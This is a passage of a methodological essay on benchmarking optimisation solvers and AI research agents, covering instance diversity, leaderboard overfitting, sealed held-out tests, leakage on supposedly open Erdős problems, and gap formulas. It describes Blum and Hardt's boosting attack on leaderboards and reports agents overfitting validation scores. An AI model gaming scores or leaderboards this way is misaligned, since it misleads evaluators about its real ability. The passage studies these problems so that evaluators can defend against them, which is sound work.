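TSCS wins twice as often as SACP on the random instances, but SACP wins slightly more often on the adjusted ones. TSCS's small lead in the bottom row depends on how many instances of each type the researchers happened to generate.

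The analysis starts by measuring 32 features of every instance, including the number of courses, how often courses compete for the same teacher, and the "slack" (seats available minus seats required). A program then keeps the features that correlate with either method's results, groups those that largely duplicate one another, and picks one from each group, which leaves seven features.

It then plots each instance as a point on a plane, where both coordinates are weighted sums of the seven features. The program chooses the weights so that features and results change as steadily as possible across the map, for example with large instances on the left and tightly constrained ones at the bottom. It also uses the highest and lowest values of each feature to estimate a boundary beyond which no instance is likely to exist.

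Next, the program marks each method's "footprint", the region where the results suggest that it performs well. A footprint is convincing if it is large, contains many tested instances and includes few failures. Footprints can also help choose a method for a new instance. Always choosing TSCS would give the best available result, or tie for it, on 74.4% of the instances, and always choosing SACP would do so on 70.6%. Choosing by position on the map raised the share to 87.7%. The map also helps explain the difference between the two methods. SACP did best when slack was above 400, and TSCS did best when it was between 200 and 400.

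Finally, the researcher looks for empty regions inside the boundary, which represent types of instance that nobody has tested. The researcher can fill these regions by running a generator with different settings or by using a search that gradually alters existing instances until they fall inside one, and then repeats the analysis.

The 21 real timetables from Udine were larger than the random instances and had fewer conflicts over teachers, so the random ones were a poor substitute. But the Udine timetables were easy for both programs, and results near them on the map were too mixed to recommend either, so a competition that used them could hardly separate its two leading entries.

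The method has spread well beyond timetabling. *instancespace* (2025), which presents a Python version of the software, lists uses including autonomous driving and sports scheduling. The method requires some judgement. Smith-Miles and Muñoz admit that the definition of a "good" result is somewhat arbitrary and strongly influences the outcome, and that finding useful features takes expertise. The map will not show an important feature if nobody thought to measure it.

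### Learned solvers on unfamiliar instances

Solvers that use machine learning are especially sensitive to the choice of instances, because developers often train and test them on instances from the same generator. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 such solvers on eight problems, using instances from competitions and public libraries. Each problem has an easy set, which the best conventional solvers now handle well, and a hard set of instances that are still open or need a lot of computing. Every solver had an hour per instance.

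One of the solvers, LEHD, is a neural network that builds a tour city by city. Its reported gap was 0.72% on a standard benchmark of random travelling salesman instances, but in FrontierCO its average gap was 10% on the easy set and 77% on the hard set. Feng and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the earlier practice of training on synthetic instances of one size, such as 1,000 cities, and testing at the same size.

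The 77% is an average that counts a missing or invalid tour as a gap of 100%, so it mixes long tours with missing ones. LEHD returned nothing within the hour on the largest instance, which has ten million cities and would require running its network about ten million times. The 10% is better evidence of a problem beyond scale, although those instances, with between 1,002 and 18,512 cities, still differ from the usual training data in both size and structure.

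In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues isolated the effect of structure using the Steiner tree problem, which asks for the network with the lowest total edge weight that connects certain points, possibly through extra junctions. They trained one neural network to predict the junctions on instances drawn in a plane and another on instances with no such geometry. The first learned quickly, but the second made no progress. A benchmark containing only instances drawn in a plane would have missed this failure.

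Hard instances can also be smaller than easy ones. The hard Steiner tree instances have at most 4,096 nodes, while the easy ones have at least 7,565. Many of the hard ones are built on hypercubes, whose regular structure is difficult for solvers to exploit.

Feng and colleagues also tested three agents in which a language model writes and improves a solver program. The best of them, ReEvo, had an average gap of 7.25% on the easy sets and 19.25% on the hard ones, but results varied widely between problems. A program written by another agent, FunSearch, beat a leading human-designed solver on the hard vehicle routing set, yet the agents did far worse than the best conventional solver on the travelling salesman problem. Both are routing problems, so replacing one test problem with a closely related one could have reversed the conclusion. Language models have improved a great deal since these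 tests, so the gaps are out of date, but evaluations still need to include several problems.

### What varies between research problems

An evaluator of research ability might want to map open problems in a similar way. The obvious features to use are the field, the type of result, the age of the problem and the effort already put into it, but all of them are harder to measure than the position of a depot.

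Fields overlap, and the same technique may solve two problems with different labels. The type of result is often unknown in advance, since a conjecture may turn out to need either a proof or a counterexample. Age is easy to look up but a poor guide to difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom report that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI had been forgotten until Bloom's website revived them, and had solutions that only slightly modified well-known techniques. Past effort is hard to measure because most failed attempts leave no record, although published partial results can be counted. The prizes Erdős offered are a helpful sign of how important or difficult he thought a problem was, but they reflect only his opinion, and many of the problems have no prize.

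Some AI researchers measure diversity from the text of the questions instead. *General365* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of general reasoning, converts each question into an "embedding", a list of 1,536 numbers meant to capture its meaning, and projects these lists onto a plane. On that plane, its questions spread more widely than those of existing benchmarks. However, *Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering* (2025) paired each question in one multiple-choice task with its nearest neighbour by embedding, and found no obvious relation between how close the two questions were in meaning and how similarly models performed on them. Although this result comes from a single task, it shows that a wide spread of embeddings doesn't establish that a benchmark tests different abilities.

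*Qwen-Scope* (2026) proposes recording which of a model's internal features become active as it reads each question, and treating a benchmark as redundant if many of its questions activate the same features. These features may reflect how the model processes a question better than the wording does, but an evaluator would still have to check that they predict success. Instance space analysis includes this check, because it keeps only the features that correlate with results.

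For research problems, the check is expensive. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed $300 per problem, and at that price, running one system on as many problems as the timetabling study had instances would cost up to about $2.5 million. The check may also be uninformative, because if a system fails on nearly every problem, there is almost no variation in its results for the features to explain. Evaluators also cannot fill gaps at will, as they can when a generator lets them put a depot in a corner, because nobody can generate a neglected problem from 1950 that topologists care about.

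The design of the X set transfers better to open problems, because it requires no test results. Four features with three values each give 81 combinations, more than most collections of open problems could fill. But an evaluator can still choose problems so that each field, age group and level of prior effort appears about equally often.

### When seven problems count as one

Variety also affects how informative a success rate is. Of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, seven concern Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. For example, {1, 2, 5, 7} is a Sidon set, but {1, 2, 5, 6} is not, because 1 + 6 = 2 + 5. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a single new insight might settle all seven, though they would find this very surprising.

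Take that extreme case, and suppose that a system has the same probability p of solving each problem. If all 68 outcomes were independent, the variance of the number solved would be 68 · p(1 − p), and the variance of the success rate would be p(1 − p)/68. Now let the seven stand or fall together while the other 61 stay independent. The seven contribute either 0 or 7 to the total, so their variance is 7² · p(1 − p), and the variance of the success rate becomes

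(7² + 61) · p(1 − p) / 68² = p(1 − p) / 42.

The effective number of problems is therefore 68² / (7² + 61), or about 42. The success rate is as uncertain as one measured on 42 independent problems. If p is 10%, the standard error rises from 3.6 to 4.6 percentage points. The expected success rate doesn't change, but the measured rate is more likely to be far from it.

The answer is lower than 62, even though there are 61 separate outcomes and one shared one, because the shared outcome counts seven times in the score. An evaluator could get back to 62 by giving the seven problems a combined weight of one, but a system that solved all seven would then get no more credit than one that solved a single ordinary problem.

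Partial dependence reduces the effective number of problems by less. If the correlation between any two of the seven outcomes is r, the effective number is 68² / (68 + 42r), because the seven problems form 42 ordered pairs. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 52, and a correlation of 0.1 gives about 64. Nobody knows the true correlation, so an evaluator can report the result at several values of r, or at least say how many problems share a subject.

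Some problems certainly depend on each other, such as the three mutually exclusive conjectures about colouring the plane. If they too always had the same outcome, the effective number of problems would drop to about 40.

### Important problems or a representative sample

These calculations treat each problem as a random draw from a larger population, but Bloom chose the conjectures by hand from 652 open problems on the website. He chose problems whose solution, positive or negative, would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human produced it. Adamczewski and Bloom call this a "very personal and subjective judgement" and admit a heavy bias towards topics that Erdős and Bloom both like.

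The argument for choosing problems by hand is that most open problems are not very important. Bloom had criticised using the whole website as a benchmark because its problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and the attention they have received. A system could solve dozens of obscure problems without producing anything that mathematicians want to read. A solution to a problem that specialists have worked on for decades matters regardless of how the other problems were chosen.

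Only a representative sample supports a claim about the problems left out of it. If a system solved 10 of 68 problems drawn at random from the 652, we could estimate that it would solve about 96 of the 652 under the same conditions, and probably between 50 and 165. If an expert had instead picked the 68 as especially hard and interesting, we could infer very little from the same result about the other 584. Those are probably easier on average, but nobody has measured by how much.

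Using every available problem may not produce a representative sample. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had by then written in Lean. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%. But the volunteers had chosen which problems to translate, and some statements were separate parts or weaker variants of the same problem. The nine resolved statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. The 2.5% is therefore the agent's success rate on this collection of statements rather than on Erdős problems in general.

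An evaluator can get much of the benefit of both approaches by sampling within levels of importance. An expert sorts the whole list into a few levels, and the evaluator then draws problems at random from each level and reports its success rate separately. Bloom would still judge which problems are important, but would no longer choose which of those the systems attempt. The top level may be small enough to include in full. Each rate would rest on fewer problems, however, so a benchmark of 68 could support perhaps three levels before the rates became too uncertain to be useful.

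## Keeping systems from being fitted to the public problems

Once a set of problems is public, developers can raise their systems' scores on it without making the systems any better at new problems. This overfitting happens in three ways. A developer may adjust a method until it does well on the test instances (tuning). Someone may pick the highest of many scores that differ partly by luck (selection). Or the system may already have seen the solution (leakage). A remedy for one often doesn't prevent the others.

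### Tuning a rule on six customers

In the delivery example, the dispatcher started each van with the nearest customer and produced a 52 km plan. Suppose a developer changes the rule so that each van starts with the farthest customer still waiting and then goes to the nearest one from there. On the same six customers, the new rule assigns F, E and B to one van and D, C and A to the other, which is the optimal 40 km plan.

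The new rule's apparently big improvement does not hold for every set of customers. For six other customers at (0, 1), (−2, 2), (−2, 8), (2, 5), (2, 6) and (2, 7), where a negative number means west of the depot, the old rule produces a 38 km plan and the new one a 44 km plan. A developer who tries twenty rules on a single instance will probably find one that suits it by chance.

With 100 instances such an accident is less likely, but a research field may use the same 100 for a decade. *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge* (Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 of the 100 vehicle routing instances in the X set now have solutions proved optimal, and that nobody has improved a best known solution in the set since June 2021. Anyone who designs a routing heuristic today can check every small change against these near-perfect reference values and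 keep the changes that help on those instances.

### The best of 100 entries

Picking the highest-scoring system can mislead even if nobody tunes anything. Suppose 100 teams enter equally good methods. Each score is the method's true quality plus a random error, because the test has a limited number of cases. The errors average out to zero across all entries, but the top entry ranks first because it had the largest error in its favor, so its score overstates its quality.

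If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the truth. With a true accuracy of 60% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, the top entry would score about 62.5%. The excess grows slowly with the number of entries, from 1.5 standard deviations for 10 entries to 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000.

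In practice the errors are rarely independent, because all the entries face the same cases. An unusually easy test raises every score, so it doesn't help any one entry win. If the correlation between any two errors is r, the winner's advantage over the average entry is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The simplest fix is to score the winner again on new cases, where its earlier luck does not carry over.

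Entrants who learn from each score can do far more damage. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a "boosting attack" on competitions like Kaggle's, where entrants predict hidden labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard. An entrant who knows nothing about the labels submits 1,000 lists of random yes-or-no answers. About half score above 50% by luck. The entrant keeps only those and builds a final list from their majority answer to each question. Each of the kept lists matches the hidden labels slightly more than half the time, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 labels, the final list would score about 61%, compared with about 52.6% for the best single list, but it would score 50% on new questions.

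### Limiting what the leaderboard reveals

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, displays a new score only if it beats the entrant's last displayed score by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and displayed scores are rounded to the nearest point. A first entry with 70.2% accuracy appears as 70%. A second, with 70.8%, misses the margin, so the leaderboard shows 70% again and the entrant can't tell whether it was slightly better or much worse. A third, with 71.4%, appears as 71%.

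This works because the displayed score can rise at most about 100 times, however many entries arrive, and the other replies reveal very little about the hidden labels. For k submissions and n labels, Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the displayed score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Under the boosting attack, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows like (k/n)^(1/2), which is far worse when k is large. Blum and Hardt also give a version that needs no preset margin and instead requires each new entry to beat the best so far by at least one standard error of the difference between them.

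When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard. Hardly any overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm when entrants compete honestly. The evidence that it protects against cheating comes from the simulated attack. Blum and Hardt suggest that real entrants may overfit less than theory allows because they use the leaderboard only to see whether their latest entry is clearly better than their last, which is how the Ladder would force them to use it.

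The protection weakens if one entrant holds many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer who enters many variants of one model under different names would gain the same advantage.

### A routing contest on new instances

An organiser who can easily generate new instances can let everyone tune their systems as much as they like, then test them on different instances. CVRPLib, the online library that keeps the X set and its records, did this in its Best Known Solution Challenge. In August 2025 it released a program for generating practice instances, but it kept the 100 official ones, the XL set, confidential until the contest began on 12 January 2026. The official instances have between 1,000 and 10,000 customers, and their average route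 length ranges from about 3 customers to almost 190. The long routes are included because some delivery companies now run routes of that length.

Teams had 30 days to beat the starting records, with no limit on computing. Each record earned its team a point for every day it stood, plus five if it was still standing at the end. A checker verified every plan, but the website published only the plan's length. A rival who saw the full plan could have made a few small changes and taken the record.

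Nineteen teams registered and submitted 1,932 improvements. By the end, 99 of the 100 instances had a new record, but the gains were small. The largest was 0.419%, and the total improvement was below 0.1% on about two-thirds of the instances. Six teams held the final records, and the winner, a team from Huawei and City University of Hong Kong, held 51 of them.

*A Three-Tier Cooperative Search Framework with LLM-Evolved Components*, by An, Chen and colleagues, describes the winning team's method. The team started with AILS-II, an existing heuristic that repeatedly disturbs a plan and repairs it, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write new versions of three of its components. One decides whether to accept a changed plan, another controls how strongly to disturb a plan, and the third chooses which customers to remove before rebuilding the routes.

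The team evolved the components before the contest, on instances from the public generator. AILS-II first ran on each training instance for five days. Each candidate component then had one hour to improve the result, so it got credit only for improving plans that were already very good. The team evaluated about 200 candidates per component over about 13 rounds, in which the model changed and combined the best ones.

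Nobody could have fitted these components to the official instances, so their success there is evidence that they work on new instances of the same kind. How much they contributed is harder to say, because An and colleagues report no run of the whole framework without the evolved parts. Variants with the evolved acceptance rules led the improvements in the first two days and then added nothing. HGS, an established method designed by people, led from day 3 to day 12, and the evolved removal rule led from day 19 to day 24. The whole effort used about 42,600 CPU-days, while a one-person team that used about ten CPU-days finished with four records.

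### A good solution or a good algorithm

Fitting a method to the official instances was acceptable for the contest's purpose. A firm that needs a plan for tomorrow's 2,000 addresses should fit its search to those addresses as closely as it can. It can try 10,000 settings and keep the shortest plan without being misled by selection, because a program can calculate each plan's length exactly. The same is true of a circle packing or a Hadamard matrix that passes an exact check. None of these needs held-out instances, which are test cases kept from developers and systems until scoring.

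A claim about an algorithm needs to be tested on held-out problems, which were not used to develop it. A firm that buys routing software wants good plans for addresses nobody has seen yet, and a laboratory that says its agent designs good heuristics is making a claim about future problems.

Queiroga and colleagues carried out both kinds of test on the XL set. Before the contest, they ran eight published methods on all 100 instances, 60 times each, for up to two hours per run. The methods' developers had never seen the instances, so the results are evidence of how well the algorithms work on new problems. AILS-II had an average gap of 0.07% from the best plans that any of the methods found, compared with 0.21% for the next best method. The contest then produced better plans, but the researchers warn against treating these as the output of one algorithm with a fixed amount of computing, because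 the leading teams combined several methods, restarted from earlier plans and used very unequal amounts of computing.

Records can be valuable even when they provide little evidence about the method that produced them. According to CVRPLib, businesses usually care more about finding a good plan quickly than about improving it by a fraction of a percent, but in mathematics only an exceptionally good solution may be of any use. For example, within weeks of the release of AlphaEvolve's mathematical constructions, researchers using a conventional optimisation package had beaten four of them. The original constructions were still improvements on earlier work, but they weren't evidence that AlphaEvolve searches better than conventional software.

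The XL instances could test methods on unseen problems only once. They have been public since January 2026, so later methods can be tuned on them, just as methods could be tuned on the X set. An evaluator can generate another hundred instances, but good results on those may not carry over to other kinds of instance, as with the neural solver LEHD.

### Sealed tests for research agents

Tuning is a more acute problem with agents that do machine learning research, because most of what they do is tune repeatedly against a score. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, gives an agent 24 hours on each of 29 tasks, such as making a language model run faster on ordinary processors. The agent may submit as often as it likes and sees a validation score each time. Whenever a submission sets a new validation record, the harness also scores it on a hidden test, and the agent does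 not see the result. The agents have no internet access, so they cannot look up a solution during the run.

The main measure is the average hidden-test reward over the whole 24 hours, counting at each moment the submission with the best validation score so far. Overfitting lowers this average. Suppose an agent's leading submission has a hidden reward of 0.2 for the first six hours, and a later one has 0.5 for the next twelve. For the last six hours, the leading submission is one that does better on validation but earns only 0.4 on the hidden test. The average is (6 × 0.2 + 12 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.4) / 24 = 0.40, but it would have been 0.425 without the last submission. Bespoke Labs shows a real drop of this kind in a run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

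Bespoke Labs also reports how far each model's validation results exceed its hidden-test results, but cautions that this gap "alone does not prove overfitting". The hidden cases may be harder. An evaluator could check this by scoring both sets with a method that was fixed in advance and never tuned on the validation cases. That method's gap would measure the difference in difficulty, and a larger gap for an agent would suggest overfitting. In these runs, models that submitted more often did not do better on the hidden tests, and the correlation was weakly negative (−0.26).

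*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates development from scoring more strictly. An agent receives the code of a real research project and has four hours on one GPU to improve the algorithm that trains the project's model. During that time it can check its work against a proxy, a quick approximate measure, as often as it likes. It submits only source code, which the benchmark runs from scratch for up to 12 hours. An evaluator that the agent has never had access to then scores the resulting model. Nothing the agent trained or saved carries over, so it can't submit a model that scored well by chance in one run.

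The score is 0.1 for matching the project's original algorithm and 1 for the best value the measure allows. Across ten projects and 29 configurations of six systems, the average was 0.166, and the best system averaged 0.250. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent left the project worse than it found it or with no working model. Of the submissions with classifiable changes, just over half altered only things like running time and settings, and these averaged 0.126. The rest changed how the model learns and averaged 0.226, though stronger systems also attempted such changes more often.

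The sealed final test has two small weaknesses. On some tasks, the proxy uses examples from the same collection as the final test, because a separate full evaluation would have taken too long. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that they separate access and timing but not always the examples, so an agent can still tune its code on cases that later count. The final score is also the best of the model's last three saved versions, which slightly inflates it. If the three scores had independent errors, the best would be about 0.85 standard deviations too high, but the bias is probably smaller here because the versions come from the same run. The original algorithm is scored the same way, so most of this bias should cancel out in the comparison.

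A tougher test changes the whole benchmark, not only the cases. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) selects improved versions of an agent on one benchmark and then compares them on others, including programming contests, Kaggle competitions and weather forecasting. An agent whose improvements were specific to the first benchmark would gain little on the others.

### Establishing that a problem is open

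The main danger with an open problem is leakage. In October 2025, people at OpenAI publicly credited GPT-5 with solving several Erdős problems that were listed as open, but GPT-5 had found the solutions in the existing literature.

The mistake was easy to make because a problem labeled "open" on Bloom's website might already have been solved. Sawhney and Sellke (2025), who describe the literature search in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, explain that the label meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. At the end of that month, 685 of the 1,105 listed problems had this label. Erdős's problems are scattered over many publications, and so are their solutions, some of which most mathematicians had forgotten. Finding the solutions was useful because people had been wasting effort on solved problems,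 but it was evidence of skill at searching rather than the mathematical skill that had been publicly claimed.

An evaluator can never prove that no old journal contains a solution, but can specify the problem's exact statement, search for it under other names and in neighbouring fields, ask specialists, and record the date of the last check. The exact statement matters because a problem may be partly solved. Adamczewski and Bloom mention one Erdős problem with two of its three parts settled and another for which only a variant has been resolved, and both problems remain open. Language models are now good tools for the search, as GPT-5 showed. The search is worth repeating after a system succeeds, because the system's proof may use terms that lead to an older paper.

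Some doubt will remain about whether a problem is still unsolved, and it is better to estimate the probability of a public solution than to simply call the problem "open". Koucký and Rozhoň's *TCS500 benchmark* lists problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026, and gives each a probability that a public solution now exists. It labels a problem "Likely open" below 10%, "Public solution likely" above 90%, and "Uncertain" in between. It also records the earliest public date found for each solution. Adding the probabilities gives the expected number of problems with public solutions. If 100 problems each have a 5% chance of having one, about five probably do, so a system that can search the web might solve five without any new mathematics.

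Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, measured how much difference such solutions make. They took 40 mathematics problems that had been open at the start of 2026 and had since been solved, and gave seven AI models three hours per problem to produce a proof in Lean. They ran every model twice, once letting it stop when it wanted and once urging it to continue, under three conditions:

| Condition | What the model could look up | Problems solved, out of 40 |
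|---|---|---|
| Closed book | Nothing | 0 to 7 |
| Frozen retrieval | Only material public before 6 January 2026 | 0 to 5 |
| Live web | Everything | 1 to 27 |

Access to the older literature (the middle row) did not help systematically, so the large gain from the live web came from material published after the problems were solved. The logs show that 167 of the 181 successes with web access came from attempts that had fetched a known source of the solution. On one Erdős problem, all 28 attempts in the first two conditions failed, but 11 of 14 attempts with web access succeeded, each after opening a page that led to the published proof.

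Leakage can also affect the closed-book results, because a model may have learned a solution in training. Excluding problems solved before the model's training cutoff doesn't fully prevent this. For 21 of the 40 problems, an OpenAI system had produced the key mathematics, and a later OpenAI model may have learned from that work before it was public. Yao and colleagues therefore also report each model's results without the problems its own developer had solved. The low closed-book scores don't establish the limit of what AI can do, because three hours is short for a research problem and several models gave up within minutes when allowed to.

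Some labels needed correcting even in this careful collection. When Yao and colleagues reviewed an earlier version with 90 problems, they found one "newly solved" problem whose answer had long been in the literature and four "open" problems that had been solved during 2026.

### What each safeguard costs

The four main safeguards differ in what they protect against and in who has to pay for them:

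| Safeguard | Protects against | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh instances | Tuning, selection and leakage | Computing new reference solutions | Needs a generator |
| Unpublished solutions | Leakage | Specialists' time | Each problem works once |
| Date cut-offs | Leakage | Problems lost from the test | Training dates and solution dates are uncertain |
| Partial holdout | Tuning and leakage | A smaller sample for each comparison | Detects only large effects |

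Where they are available, new instances give the broadest protection for the least effort. A generator can produce a hundred routing instances with almost no effort, but finding good reference solutions takes much more computation. The eight methods that Queiroga and colleagues ran before the contest each used up to five CPU-days per instance, or about 4,000 CPU-days in all. An evaluator who only wants to compare methods with each other can skip most of that computation. Research problems, however, have no generator that can supply new instances.

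Unpublished solutions are the closest replacement. First Proof uses them, but a specialist has to solve each problem and withhold the solution until the test. After that, the solution is no longer secret. Ten such problems therefore take far more human work than a hundred delivery instances.

Date cut-offs cost almost no money, but they can leave very few problems to test on. OpenFrontiers has 40 problems. For a model whose training data ends in June 2026, excluding those solved earlier or by the model's own developer leaves 30 if the developer is Anthropic and 15 if it is OpenAI. Only five remain for one Chinese model with a September cut-off. The loss grows as AI systems solve more problems, and the cut-off has to change with every new model.

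A partial holdout is useful when a developer already has some of the answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 test problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held out the other 20. Across two runs in October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once. Five were among the held-out problems (25% of that group) and three were among those OpenAI could see (11%). If access made no difference and both groups were equally hard, we would expect three or four of the eight to be held out, so there is no sign that OpenAI's access helped. With only eight problems solved, though, a moderate advantage could easily go unnoticed.

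This check also stops working when a benchmark becomes too easy. A system that solves 97% of the problems must solve nearly all of them in both groups, whether or not its developer has seen the answers.

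## Scoring one solution against a reference

A checker can report that a delivery plan is 52 km long, but a reader who doesn't know the instance can't tell whether that is good. Johnson's slides, *Comparability*, list six ways to report a solution's quality: the raw value alone, or a comparison with the optimum, an estimate of the optimum, the best-known solution, a bound, or the result of another heuristic.

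### What each standard tells a reader

The raw value never goes out of date, and anyone who has the same instance can compare a new plan with it. Without the instance, the value is nearly useless, because a researcher who generates six other addresses and finds a 48 km plan can't tell whether the new method is better or the customers live closer together.

The excess over the optimum shows exactly how much a solution can still improve, but it limits the test to instances that have already been solved, a practice Johnson objects to. Bill Cook, one of the developers of the exact solver Concorde, ran it on 10,000 random travelling salesman instances with 1,000 cities each. The shortest run took 7.1 seconds and the longest 38.3 hours. An evaluator who stopped every run after an hour would exclude the instances that are hardest for Concorde, even though they are no larger than the others.

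Researchers can compute a solution's excess over the best-known solution for any public instance. Johnson complains that many authors leave out either the value they compared with or the instance, so nobody can check the figure. Even when a paper provides both, readers usually can't tell whether the best-known solutions for different instances are equally close to optimal. A tour 1% longer than the best-known one might be 1% longer than the optimum on one instance and 4% longer on another.

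The advantage of a bound is that no solution can pass it. However, a solution's gap to the bound is its distance from the optimum plus the optimum's distance from the bound. In the delivery example, even the optimal 40 km plan is 33% above the 30 km bound. The Held–Karp bound for the travelling salesman problem is much tighter, but many problems have no comparably tight bound.

Johnson calls comparison with another heuristic "the ultimate fallback option", because it works on any instance. But other researchers must be able to run exactly the same heuristic, and its name rarely gives them enough detail. The Christofides algorithm, for example, builds a route that visits some cities more than once, then takes shortcuts past the repeats. Textbook guarantees hold whichever shortcuts a programmer chooses, but the choice affects the length of the tour. Johnson therefore recommends using a simple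 heuristic that has no random steps and can be specified in a few words, or else publishing the source code.

### An estimate that made tours look better than optimal

For random instances, an evaluator can sometimes estimate the average optimum without solving the instances in the test. In 1959 Beardwood, Halton and Hammersley showed that the length of the shortest tour through n cities placed at random in a square with sides of length 1 approaches C√n as n grows, where C is a constant. They estimated C at 0.75 from hand solutions of two instances, with 202 and 400 cities. In 1977 Stein estimated it at 0.765 from computer simulations, and many researchers then treated 0.765√n as the optimal length.

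Using Cook's exact solutions, Johnson puts the constant at about 0.7124. For a million cities, √n is 1,000, so the optimal tour length is about 712.4, while the old estimate gives 765. A heuristic tour of length 748 would be 5.0% longer than optimal, but scoring it against the old estimate would make it look 2.2% shorter than optimal.

A reader who sees a negative gap can at least tell that something is wrong. The error would be harder to notice with a tour of 780, because its reported excess would be a respectable 2.0% even though the tour is 9.5% too long.

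The error also changes with the size of the instance. Cities near the edge of the square have no neighbours on one side, which makes tours longer, and smaller instances have a larger share of their cities near the edge. The ratio of the optimum to √n therefore falls towards 0.7124 as n grows. A heuristic whose true gap stayed the same would appear to improve on larger instances.

Even a correct estimate of the average can mislead about a single instance. If one instance has an optimum 3% below the average, a tour 3% longer than that optimum will look optimal. Johnson accepts the method only if the estimate is consistently close to the average optimum and the individual optima vary little. In most applications Johnson had seen, at least one of these conditions failed. The method also requires instances drawn from a known random distribution, so it can't be used on a firm's real addresses or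 a list of open research problems.

### Gaps near a record and beyond it

After choosing a reference, the evaluator needs a formula. The ordinary gap, (value − reference) / reference, has no upper limit when lower values are better, so one terrible solution can dominate an average. Feng and colleagues instead use the "primal gap" in FrontierCO. For a solution x with cost c(x), and a reference with cost c\*, it is

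|c(x) − c\*| / max(|c(x)|, |c\*|).

The gap is defined as 1 if x is infeasible or the two costs have opposite signs, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

Another common score assigns 0 to a starting solution and 1 to a reference solution:

(value − start) / (reference − start).

RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, uses this scale. The formula works whether higher or lower values are better, because the signs cancel.

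The delivery example shows how these measures differ. Suppose the start is the dispatcher's 52 km plan and the reference is the published 42 km plan. Swapping customers E and F in the published plan lengthens it to 44 km.

| Plan | Ordinary gap | Primal gap | Score from start to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher's, 52 km | 23.8% | 19.2% | 0 |
| Published with E and F swapped, 44 km | 4.8% | 4.5% | 0.8 |
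| Published, 42 km | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Optimal, 40 km | −4.8% | 4.8% | 1.2 |

The primal gap ranks the plans correctly until one beats the reference. Because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference, an improvement counts as an error, and the optimal plan ranks slightly behind the 44 km one. This cannot happen when the reference is a proved optimum. When the reference is only the best-known solution, the evaluator should either drop the absolute value or update the reference before calculating the gaps.

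The sign rule matters for objectives such as profit. If the reference plan earns €100, a plan that earns €1 has a gap of 99%, while plans that lose €1, lose €1 million or break a constraint all have a gap of 100%. A reference of 0 causes a similar problem. If the reference timetable has no clashes, timetables with one clash and with 500 both have a gap of 100%. FrontierCO largely avoids these problems because none of its eight objectives can change sign.

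Percentage gaps also depend on what the objective includes. Suppose every plan begins with a fixed 58 km run from a factory to the depot. The dispatcher's plan is now 110 km long and the published one 100 km, so the ordinary gap falls from 24% to 10% although the delivery routes are the same. The score from start to reference doesn't change, because the extra 58 km cancels out.

That score depends on the quality of the starting solution instead. Say the record on a large instance is 100,000, and two systems reach 100,200 and 100,100. If the start is 110,000, they score 0.98 and 0.99. If it is 101,000, they score 0.8 and 0.9. A poor start makes near-record solutions look almost the same. It also makes a new record look trivial. With a start of 110,000, a solution of 99,900 would score only 1.01, even if experts had failed for years to shorten the record by a single unit.

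### Records that change within days

All the scores in the delivery example would change if somebody published the 40 km plan. Such changes are frequent on public instances. CVRPLib's *Updates* (2026) logs new best-known solutions to the library's vehicle routing instances. Anyone can submit a solution, and CVRPLib checks it before listing it. Anyone who claims that a solution is optimal must also provide a citable description of the method.

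A reference can change quickly, as it did for XTW-n895, one of the instances with delivery time windows. On 11 November 2026, its best-known solution used 22 vehicles and covered a distance of 50,342. On 19 November, Aleksandr Chernikov submitted a plan with 21 vehicles and a distance of 56,608. Although the distance was 12% longer, the plan became the new record because the number of vehicles takes priority, as it does in SINTEF's rankings. By 24 November, Chernikov and two other entrants had reduced the distance for 21 vehicles to 53,126. A 21-vehicle plan with a distance of 54,000 would therefore have been 4.6% shorter than the record on 19 November but 1.6% longer than the record five days later.

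Best-known solutions are also uneven references, because people have tried much harder to beat some than others. For another of these instances, XTW-n1001, CVRPLib listed 19 improved solutions between 4 and 22 November. In the older X set, Queiroga and colleagues had reported earlier in the year that no record had been broken since June 2021. Yuchen Shi of Tongji University improved one on 22 November, with solutions of 114,414 and 114,413, which differ by less than 0.001%. A plan 0.1% longer than a record that has stood through years of attempts is probably about 0.1% from the optimum, but on a new instance, a plan 0.1% longer than the record could be much further from it.

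A record may also combine the work of several groups. On 16 November, the independent researcher Irfan Mahmutogullari submitted six records for very large instances, including two from the XL set, obtained by "AI-assisted local re-optimization" starting from the previous records. Several other entrants in November also started from published plans. A method that starts from scratch and finishes 0.5% behind such a record may still be better than any method that contributed to it. The label "AI-assisted" also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI.

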